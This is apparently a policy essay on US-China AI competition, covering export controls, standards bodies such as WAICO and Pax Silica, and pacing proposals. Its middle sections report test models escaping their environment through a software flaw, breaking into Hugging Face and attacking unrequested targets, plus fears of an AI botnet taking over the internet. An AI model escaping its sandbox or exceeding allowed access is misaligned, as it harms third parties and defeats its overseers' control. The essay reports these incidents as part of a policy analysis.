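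Anthropic can say that Kimi K3 shows why the government must close the loopholes. Its forecast of a 12- to 24-month lead assumes that smuggling, rented chips and distillation explain why China has stayed close despite having far less compute. Chinese researchers may instead be good at getting more from fewer chips. Anthropic thinks these gains cannot make up for the shortage, because finding them also takes compute. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes the company for not considering evidence against its beliefs. Closing the loopholes would test Anthropic's explanation, which would be wrong if the gap then stayed the same.

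The US government would also have to stick to the policy. In December 2025, Chhabra urged senators to oppose selling China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has since allowed H200 shipments under certain conditions.

### Damage to later cooperation

Critics say that pursuing a lead wrecks the cooperation it is supposed to make possible. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *the agi entente delusion*, argues that the entente strategy also harms American security. Paul Triolo makes the most detailed case against export controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. He estimates that disruption to the chip industry has cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that China retaliated by restricting critical minerals and rare earths. He also fears that Beijing might act against Taiwan, which produces much of the world's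 supply of advanced chips, if it believed that American companies were about to build human-level AI with those chips.

Triolo argues that no global safety rules can work without China, and that US policy is pushing China out of the forums where experts would write them. American blacklists have made it harder for several leading Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences. He would instead start with a bilateral channel, looser controls on chips used to run models, and Chinese membership of industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

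Anthropic disputes the charge that controls have pushed China to make its own chips, pointing out that China's major chip programmes began years before the controls and that Chinese AI executives complain of a shortage. Chhabra replies that critics should ask how far China would have come without the controls. These answers are reasonable on whether the controls slow China down, but they do not address the harm to trust. Triolo's approach also has a weakness, since the United States would be giving up some of its leverage before China had promised anything.

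Tighter chip controls did not stop Trump and Xi from agreeing on joint guardrails in November 2026. Such controls are more likely to damage cooperation among engineers and researchers, whose work matters more for standards. Standards committees need experts who know one another and can attend meetings. A lead-first policy could limit this damage by exempting standards work and safety research from its restrictions.

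### Commercial interests

Export controls and action against distillation would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, some of which give away models that compete with its paid ones. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) quotes Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI institute in Shenzhen, who suspects that Anthropic supports such measures for this reason, and reports similar doubts from the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya. In late November 2026, Amodei endorsed three bills to tighten export controls. By then Anthropic also had shareholders to please, as it had made its stock-market debut two weeks earlier in the largest public offering in history.

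However, some of Anthropic's positions hurt its own business. It loses customers by refusing to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and the waiting periods that Amodei proposes would slow his own company. Some of the opponents also have interests at stake. Nvidia and other chipmakers lose sales when Washington tightens controls, and Chinese state media speak for the government that the controls target.

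Commercial interest matters most where outsiders cannot easily check a claim. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats when they had privileged information and something to gain. Claims about the scale of distillation are hard to check because much of the evidence is in the American companies' account records. OpenAI and Google have condemned the practice too, and Anthropic cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that described it as a "back door" for the country's AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry denies that distillation happens on an industrial scale.

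## The view that shared danger, not calm, brings agreement

Supporters of the prediction expect cooperation once both rivals can relax, while supporters of a lead-first policy think it is enough for one of them to be able to relax. Other writers think governments agree when they are frightened, or when neither side can count on winning. The usual historical examples are the Cuban missile crisis, after which Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, and the sinking of the Titanic, which led to the first international treaty on safety at sea. If these writers are right, a slowdown could make agreement less likely by removing the fear.

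### Crisis

Chatham House thinks a durable system of AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighs the drawbacks of coordinating. It describes four barriers to acting sooner.

The first is deadlock between the United States and China. Even apart from the race, Washington has no incentive to limit its companies by treaty, because it can regulate them at home. The second is weak international institutions. The United Nations cannot overrule its members, and it works by consensus, so it tends to settle for what its least willing member will accept. The third is the imbalance between governments and companies. Regulators lack the staff and computing power to test frontier models themselves. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories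 spend in a week. The fourth is the loss of shared facts. Governments increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence and who has the authority to judge it.

A slower race would weaken only the first of these barriers, and only partly, because the US government would still prefer to regulate at home. The barriers therefore count against the prediction even if no crisis comes.

Under Chatham House's framework, a slowdown has an uncertain effect on cooperation because it makes coordination easier but also makes inaction less harmful. A crisis makes inaction much more harmful and leaves coordination about as difficult as before.

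A crisis cannot give the United Nations enforcement powers or regulators more engineers. Chatham House itself doubts that any existing international body is well suited to managing an AI crisis. Governments that disagree about evidence would also have to agree on what had happened before they could agree on a remedy. A frightened government can set up a hotline or ban a dangerous use fairly quickly, but standards bodies need much longer to write a test, and the fear may have passed before they finish.

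### Evenly matched rivals

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched recent American reasoning models. Many people in the United States concluded that their country had to race harder. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) doubted that China had caught up, but argued that if it had, both countries should want a truce.

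They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts at the beginning should run. If both start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should. A close contest makes the race worth less on average and its possible results more extreme, which matters to anyone who dislikes gambling with survival.

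For illustration, suppose each government values dominating the other at 100, being dominated at 0, and the present balance of power at 60. A government with a 90 percent chance of winning the race expects 90 from it and will refuse to call it off. A government with a 50 percent chance expects only 50, so it prefers the present balance. Both governments want a truce only while each has between a 40 and a 60 percent chance of winning. The example supports doubts that a country with a large lead would negotiate.

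Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that the rewards of a lead may grow faster than the lead itself. An AI system that is 5 percent better than the rival's might win a country an extra 5 percent of world output, while one that is 10 percent better might win an extra 20 percent. They answer that extra effort brings the least reward when two competitors are level, and that the rival can then easily match it. This answer is weaker if one breakthrough could give a country a lead large enough to bring the bigger rewards. Companies that expect to automate AI research soon have reason to think it could.

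Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a small lead makes racing teams careless is compatible with the parity argument, because the teams in their model cannot cancel the race. The danger of a close race makes stopping it more valuable. Each country would still do best if it raced while the other held back, so a truce also needs some protection against cheating.

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two governments would share control and tax revenue equally. As long as this laboratory had the best models, each country would have less need to know what the other's companies were doing. Their precedent for mutual transparency is New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, though they acknowledge that its inspection arrangements broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

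So far, American leaders have mostly responded to Chinese progress by calling for more competition. Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call", and Amodei cited it as a reason to tighten chip controls. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in 2026, the White House said the company had trained it on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand, which made China's progress look like the result of a loophole. If Washington thinks it can still pull ahead by closing loopholes, it does not consider itself level with China, and Goldstein and Salib's argument would apply only once it stopped believing this.

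### Agreement before the slowdown

In the prediction, a slowdown comes first and agreement follows. Many people inside the leading companies think only an agreement could slow the race.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. Days later, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that soon had 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

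The signers argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. They said that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown across the industry. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. If they are right about the pressure, governments that wait for the race to slow before negotiating may wait indefinitely.

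The signers call for the means to slow AI development, but their statement doesn't specify when to use them, and they disagree on other points. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Sawyer signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

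Some company leaders have also asked for common standards while the race continues. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called for a new international standards body to set protocols for new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea. This is evidence that demand for standards does not depend on a slowdown, although company leaders give up nothing by endorsing a body that does not exist.

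The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, used the employees' statement as the starting point for 23 policy recommendations. It considers "pacing" too vague and proposes a conditional version. Experts would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into safety research, defences against AI misuse, or making existing AI more widely useful. IFP says capabilities might still improve much faster under this arrangement than they do today. The arrangement could therefore operate while the race is still fast.

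Two of IFP's 23 recommendations concern international cooperation, and seven would extend the American lead. IFP estimates that lead at about eight months and thinks policy could, at best, extend it to more than two years. It also wants the United States and China to use their new dialogue on AI risk to write shared guidelines for periods of very rapid progress. It points out that companies from both countries signed the same safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Verification is a larger problem, and IFP says barely 50 people worldwide are working on it as a technical field.

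In September, Amodei (2026) took up the employees' theme in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for wanting slower progress. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

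He had thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
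2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anderson Morris's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* reports that Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei did not want the second step to wait for legislation. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should voluntarily set standards together in the meantime.

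Kumari reports that Amodei described several levels of agreement for the third step. Governments could start by prohibiting certain dangerous uses, then test models for acute risks, create a global standards body and perhaps limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. He thought a broad limit on the speed of AI development would be much harder, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous. An agreement would need either strong verification or terms narrow enough that cheating brought no decisive military advantage. So in Amodei's plan, common tests and a standards body are more achievable than a general slowdown and could come before it.

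Amodei combines this plan with his view that the United States should secure a lead first. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls for coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. China would have to cooperate with a plan that is partly meant to hold it back. Some proposals go further and call for the United States and China to halt frontier development together, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable.

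In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but objects that Amodei's own company is winning it. He asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. A limit on the rate of progress can protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect, which is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set it.

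Some people who share these fears put a slowdown before agreement. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, treats the slowdown as a precondition because it would give time to develop verification, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. That order is close to the prediction's, but it leaves open why rivals would slow down before they could check on each other. Embedded evaluators would partly solve this problem, because a company can admit them without waiting for anyone else. They would reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials trusted them, and Chinese companies would have to admit them too before Washington was reassured about China.

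### Waiting for clearer evidence

A government might reasonably want to know how dangerous AI is before it gives anything up. The evidence on whether automated research had already sped up AI progress was still mixed in summer 2026. IFP reports that Anthropic's Mythos models were on a steeper trend in the company's own tests, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August.

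Waiting is risky because a sudden acceleration would settle the question by producing the dangerous systems. Relations between the two governments might also have broken down by then. According to the parity argument, both governments want a truce only while the winner is uncertain. Goldstein and Salib share the worry that the side expecting to fall behind might attack first.

This is a stronger argument for preparing early than for signing detailed rules early, since such rules could soon be out of date. Meeting the other side's experts, developing ways to check whether promises are kept and agreeing on whom to call in an emergency would remain useful even if the forecasts were wrong. Dawn Song, a researcher at Meta who signed the employees' statement, warns in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* that nobody can reliably build such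 capabilities during a crisis.

### Blame, secrecy and hasty rules

A shared danger can also drive rivals apart. The COVID-19 pandemic threatened both the United States and China, and the two governments spent much of it arguing about who was to blame. An AI accident could be more divisive, because a government might not know whether it was facing a malfunction, a criminal or a deliberate attack.

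Those responsible may also hide what happened. Chatham House notes that developers have strong security reasons not to disclose weaknesses in their systems. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic then looked for similar cases among its own models and found three. Both companies' responses were encouraging, but the attacks put little strain on international relations because they came from American companies' own tests, did little economic damage and gave no government a reason to accuse another. A Chinese system breaking into an American bank would strain relations much more.

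Fear can also produce poor rules. IFP worries that a public backlash will lead to blunt measures such as broad bans on new data centres, which would also hold back safety research and useful applications. New York has already paused permits for the largest new data centres, and several US senators have proposed a national moratorium. Because such rules are domestic, they could slow American companies without bringing the United States closer to a common standard with China.

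### Government responses to the 2026 incidents

The US government had begun to take more interest in oversight before the July break-in. IFP says the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos led the government to restrict deployment. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order giving the government 90 days to review powerful new models before release, but he postponed it after the industry objected. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. He had abolished the earlier review 17 months before. The administration was apparently worried about what AI could do before any agents escaped, and the companies had already persuaded it to shorten the review.

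The clearest political response to the incidents came on 29 September, when Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of protection: internal controls on models, a company team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the process. The controls should stop models from hacking or unintentionally entering technical systems, as happened in July. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards.

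The incidents probably influenced the accord, given this wording, but they were not the only pressure on the White House. Amodei's essay and the employees' statement had appeared in the same few months. The accord is voluntary, and all six executives run or represent American companies. It also did not change Trump's view of the race. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, he said the same day, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", and predicted that there would probably be no second place.

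The July event's most likely international effect was on the incident channel with China, which Amodei credits to the White House in his November essay. The channel deals with that kind of event, and the two governments announced it about two months later. But US and Chinese officials were already discussing the misuse of AI, and Xi's visit to Washington gave them a reason to announce something, so they might have set up the channel anyway.

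Other official responses show less movement. The British broadcaster LBC, which published Anderson Morris's article, also reported that the UK government had rejected a call for a "kill switch" to stop an attack by rogue AI. Washington and Beijing continued their dispute over chip controls.

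## The view that standards are part of the rivalry

The views so far assume that governments would want common standards if they were calm enough, far enough ahead or frightened enough. Other writers think the United States and China compete over standards just as they do over chips and customers. If so, a slower race might well make standards the main subject of AI policy, but each power would try to get its own adopted.

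### How a standard brings advantage

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that setting standards strengthens a country's technological lead and gives its companies an edge in world markets.

Patents are one source of that edge. If a standard requires a patented method, every company that follows the standard needs a licence. The patent's owner usually promises the standards body that the fee will be reasonable, but even 50 cents on each of a billion devices comes to $500 million. Royalties matter more for compatibility standards than for testing standards, because a test of whether a model will help a hacker, for example, contains little that anyone could patent.

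A company also saves money if its own design becomes the standard. Suppose American and Chinese AI agents identify themselves in different ways, and a committee chooses the American way. Chinese companies then have to rewrite their software and persuade customers to update, while American companies change nothing. Customers who build on the winning design then find it expensive to switch. Tests have a similar effect, because a company that already passes a test at home can sell in any country that adopts it. Wong and Fedasiuk expect the spread of Chinese rules to help Chinese companies export their models and to raise costs for American ones.

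Tests also reflect values, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a safety benchmark from a think tank under China's industry ministry. Its "content safety" category covers sensitive politics, including territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. A model that called Taiwan an independent country would presumably lose marks, and any government that adopted the benchmark would also adopt that judgement. American tests are not neutral either. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk, and to check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions.

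Values can spread through products without any formal standard. Basu (2026) warns in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that a Chinese language model might automatically censor material on topics such as the right to protest, wherever people used it.

### Which standard, and who decides

The political scientist Stephen Krasner set out the theory behind this view in *Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991). The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which neither side can do better unless the other does worse. Krasner studied international communications and found that governments argued mainly about which point on the frontier to choose, and that the outcome depended on their relative power. Many other theories of cooperation focus on how rivals can reach the frontier at all.

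A simple example, with invented numbers, shows the difference:

| Choice | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the American standard | 3 | 2 |
| Both use the Chinese standard | 2 | 3 |
| Each uses its own | 1 | 1 |

Both countries do better with either common standard than with separate ones. Once they share a standard, neither gains by secretly abandoning it, so they need much less verification than they would for a pause in AI development. But each has a reason to hold out for its own standard. Krasner argued that a powerful state can win such a contest by deciding who takes part, setting the rules of the negotiation, or changing what the choices are worth to the other side, for example by offering or withholding something else. Moving first also helps. If American companies had already signed up most of the world's customers, China would get a payoff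 of 2 by adopting the American standard and 1 by staying separate.

Rivalry makes agreement harder because it leads governments to care about how much they gain compared with their rivals. Suppose the American standard would give China a gain of 2 and the United States a gain of 3, while separate standards would give each a gain of 1. If each government subtracts a fraction *r* of its rival's gain from its own, China values the American standard at 2 − 3*r* and separate standards at 1 − *r*. It therefore accepts the American standard only if *r* is below one-half.

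This supports the prediction, since a slowdown that made the two governments less hostile could lead them to adopt a common standard. But even if *r* fell to zero, China would still prefer its own standard, which it values at 3, to the American one, which it values at 2, so the two governments would still compete over whose standard to use after the race had slowed.

How much countries lose by staying separate also matters. Krasner found that powerful states did as they pleased where they could act alone, as in broadcasting to other countries and photographing them from satellites. Where they needed other countries' cooperation, as in allocating radio frequencies, governments agreed on rules, which changed with the balance of power. Protocols for AI agents resemble radio frequencies, because two agents must follow the same protocol to deal with each other. Safety tests are more like broadcasting,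 since each country can test models at home. If separate tests were worth 1.8 to each country instead of 1, *r* would have to fall below one-sixth before China accepted the American test.

### Four possible outcomes

Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) extends the argument to the rest of the world. Drezner, also a political scientist, thinks that great powers decide whether countries end up with common rules. A country is a great power in regulation if its market is so large that foreign companies cannot ignore it. In 2007 Drezner put only the United States and the European Union in this group, but China would clearly belong in it now. The result depends on how far the great powers disagree with one another and with everyone else.

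| Outcome | Among great powers | Between great powers and others | What it would look like in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | Little conflict | Little conflict | The United States, China and most other countries require the same test for hacking ability |
| Club standards | Little conflict | Much conflict | Washington and Beijing agree to restrict powerful open models and press countries that depend on those models to comply |
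| Rival standards | Much conflict | Little conflict | Each power has its own safety certificate and recruits other countries to use it |
| Sham standards | Much conflict | Much conflict | Nearly every government signs a pledge on safe AI that nobody monitors or enforces |

Drezner's main example of rival standards is genetically modified food. The United States and the European Union adopted different rules on it, and each sought supporters abroad. International financial regulation is an example of club standards, because rich countries wrote the rules in small groups and then pressed other countries to follow them.

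The prediction requires harmonised or club standards. Club standards would count as "dominant" because the rivals would adopt the same rules, but many developing countries would see them as a way for two rich suppliers to protect their position.

In Drezner's theory, a slowdown would change the outcome only if it changed what the great powers wanted. It could make them more willing to share tests of hacking ability, if each government stopped worrying that the tests would reveal its progress. It would have much less effect on tests of political content, because the Chinese Communist Party would want to control political speech whether or not AI was improving quickly.

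### The American coalition

The AI Action Plan treats standards as an export. It calls for the United States to offer its full range of AI technology, from chips to applications and standards, to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. It also accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. American diplomats are to use their position in international bodies to promote innovation and American values and counter authoritarian influence.

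Basu thinks the plan's diplomacy only opposes China and has no agenda of its own. That is a little harsh, because selling American systems is an agenda, though a commercial one. Basu's other criticism is stronger. The Trump administration has cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and left several international groups that work on digital rights and cybersecurity, so the United States has fewer people to argue for the standards it prefers.

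In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs AI needs. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes the full founding declaration. The signers intend to build and deploy only "trusted" networks and data centres, free from the control of countries of concern, and promise to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology. The declaration does not name China and contains no technical standards or tests.

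Pax Silica grew quickly. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counted 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after the June 2026 summit, but found few tangible results. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, has been open about its competitive purpose. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he said America must ensure its systems are "the global default".

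On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The signers agreed on broad definitions of the technologies and infrastructure they should protect. They also resolved to set up five working groups, including one on policies that favour innovation and one on security and resilience. The declaration again contains no technical standards. The participants had to compromise even on vocabulary. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" means "artificial intelligence" for some of them.

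The founding texts are therefore weak evidence that Washington is building a separate set of technical standards. But the word "trusted" could come to have the same effect. If members bought AI only from trusted suppliers, and trust depended on a supplier's country, no Chinese model could qualify, however well it did in safety tests. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, already calls the coalition an "exclusive small circle" that blockades the AI supply chain.

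### The Chinese organisation

China's main initiative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) puts the number of founding members at 38 by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement.

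Unlike the Pax Silica declarations, WAICO's agreement mentions technical standards. International law professor Magliveras (2026) examined the agreement article by article. One of WAICO's functions is to align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to help their systems work together. Its other functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people and encouraging open-source development. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, and any state may apply to join.

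China has no veto under the WAICO agreement. The Council must first seek consensus, and if that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. The quorum is two-thirds of all members, so if all 38 signatories joined, a meeting would need 26 of them, and 18 votes could carry a decision. China's influence is more likely to come from hosting the organisation and supplying much of the technology and training. Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* reports that Xi has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years.

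Specialists disagree about whether WAICO will set standards at all. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Central European think tank CEIAS, includes two contrasting views. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that institutions shape international practice by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks, and that WAICO's members could then promote Chinese approaches in more influential bodies. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees WAICO mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries, and expects standards to spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents.

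WAICO's early programme fits Blablová's description better. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standardisation, lists three priorities for WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: building skills and access in developing countries, matching supply with demand, and supporting the United Nations. Technical standards are not among them. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran proposed a department for AI ethics at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing.

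China also works through the older standards bodies, including SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese official, led ITU from 2015 to 2022. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, and that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. Basu thinks Beijing now puts more effort into shaping general rules and institutions than into exporting its equipment and the standards that come with it.

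### Restrictions on each other's models

The two governments have also begun to keep each other's models out. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that by July 2026 the US Defense Department and other agencies had banned Chinese models from government systems, and some state attorneys general were urging Congress to extend the ban to all government devices. MacCarthy also reports that American officials were using export controls to decide which American models foreigners could use.

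China had not approved any American models for use in the country, but the authorities tolerated Chinese researchers using them through overseas proxies. However, the authorities had recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they said would let Americans monitor users.

A complete separation would be expensive. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Airbnb reportedly uses one of Alibaba's models for customer service. American companies that depend on such models have a reason to oppose a wider ban, though American developers of competing models might support one.

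MacCarthy proposes common tests as the alternative to mutual bans. A neutral technical body would write standards for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model, including open Chinese ones, and websites that distribute models would check that each model had a certificate. Each government could then admit the other's models without having to trust the companies that made them. This is a good reason to want common tests while the race continues.

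MacCarthy suggests that China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. Relying on the American system would save China the cost of building its own but leave Washington in control of market access. The choice of the neutral body and its auditors would therefore again raise Krasner's question of whose standard to use.

### How separate are the two groups?

Many countries do not want to choose between WAICO and Pax Silica. Kazakhstan signed WAICO's founding agreement, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists it as a member of Pax Silica. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and was considering an invitation to join WAICO in September, according to CNA's *US-China AI race*. China has also invited the European Commission, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, although the Commission had already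 signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole European Union.

American and Chinese technology overlaps as well. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CNA that countries already run Chinese open models on Nvidia chips. Chinese models are cheap, and nobody abroad can switch off a model that a user has downloaded. Many countries therefore have practical reasons to keep the two systems compatible.

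Still, the overlap is limited. No G7 country or European Union member had signed WAICO's agreement when The Business Times published *Waico*. Being invited does not make a country a member, and Kazakhstan is too small to make the two powers accept the same standard. Larger buyers such as Indonesia and India would have more influence if they refused to buy systems that worked only with one side's products.

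The two groups could also recognise each other's tests instead of agreeing on a common one. A Chinese regulator would accept an American certificate for hacking risk, and an American agency would accept the Chinese equivalent. Neither government would have to adopt the other's standard, which would avoid much of the contest that Krasner describes. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) supports the general idea, arguing that different rules can achieve similar results. For example, the EU uses legal requirements to reduce bias, while Southeast Asian countries use voluntary standards and notices to users.

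Mutual recognition works only where both sides want to measure the same thing. A test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks might qualify, but a test for political content would not. Each government would also have to trust the other's laboratories, which is difficult when those laboratories may answer to a rival. Mutual recognition would be valuable cooperation, since it would save exporters most of the cost of repeated testing, but it would fall short of the prediction's threshold because the two powers would not have written the same test into law.

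Another reply is that committee seats bring less power than people fear. At ISO, China has only one vote, and other members can block a draft. In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed at ITU a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, known as New IP. Western governments and engineers strongly opposed it, and ITU did not adopt it. So a count of Chinese proposals or committee posts is a poor measure of how many standards China has shaped.

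This reply is convincing about committees but does not refute the wider view. If Blablová is right that standards spread mainly through products, the contest takes place in the market, where a large supplier does not need votes. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions, but two months later many of them signed WAICO's agreement. Signing did not oblige them to use Chinese standards, and Basu could still be right that most want to keep several partners.

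Chinese experts have also shown some willingness to build on American work. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) for the China-based World Internet Conference, lists NIST's risk management framework among the useful national efforts and calls for widely accepted standards as soon as possible. But it would put the United Nations at the centre of the system, while the United States prefers bodies and coalitions in which it has more influence. Both sides can therefore sincerely support common standards and still disagree about which bodies should write them.

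### Signs of a permanent split

The clearest sign that standards are part of the rivalry would be a demand for exclusivity. Chan thinks the question is whether Washington or Beijing will press other countries to give up its rival's technology in exchange for access to its own. Membership would become a choice between systems if, for example, Kazakhstan had to leave one group, or Singapore had to refuse Chinese models to keep buying American chips.

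Rules based on a model's origin would be another sign that standards are part of the rivalry. If a government rejects a Chinese model for failing a hacking test, it might accept an improved version, but if it rejects every Chinese model, the developer has no way to qualify. A wider American ban covering private companies would also be a sign, as would a Chinese crackdown on the proxies that researchers use.

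The split could also develop in hardware. China AI Dispatch's *The Inversion* reports that Chinese chips took 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, up from almost nothing a few years earlier. DeepSeek has since announced a move to Huawei chips, and Beijing kept Nvidia's H200 out after Washington permitted its export. Software written for Huawei chips needs extra work to run well on Nvidia's, and vice versa. This does little harm to compatibility as long as engineers can convert a new model within days. If conversion took months, or companies stopped doing it, countries could no longer easily mix the two systems.

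The most useful evidence about tests would be how regulators treat each other's results. If American and Chinese laboratories measured the same risk in the same model and got similar scores, but each government still refused the other's certificate, the obstacle would be political. If the scores differed because the laboratories used different methods, a technical committee might be able to fix the problem.

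## Whether the race is slowing

Nobody can observe how governments behave after a slowdown until one begins. Until then, the signs of whether the race is slowing are how fast frontier models improve, how much companies spend on them, how worried the American and Chinese governments are about the gap between their countries' models, and what they do about chips and regulation.

### Capability growth

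Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, and Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra. The public figures show no sign of a slowdown.

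Progress at Anthropic may have sped up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded on 5 November 2026 that its AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR says that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace would not surprise it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could have helped competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate.

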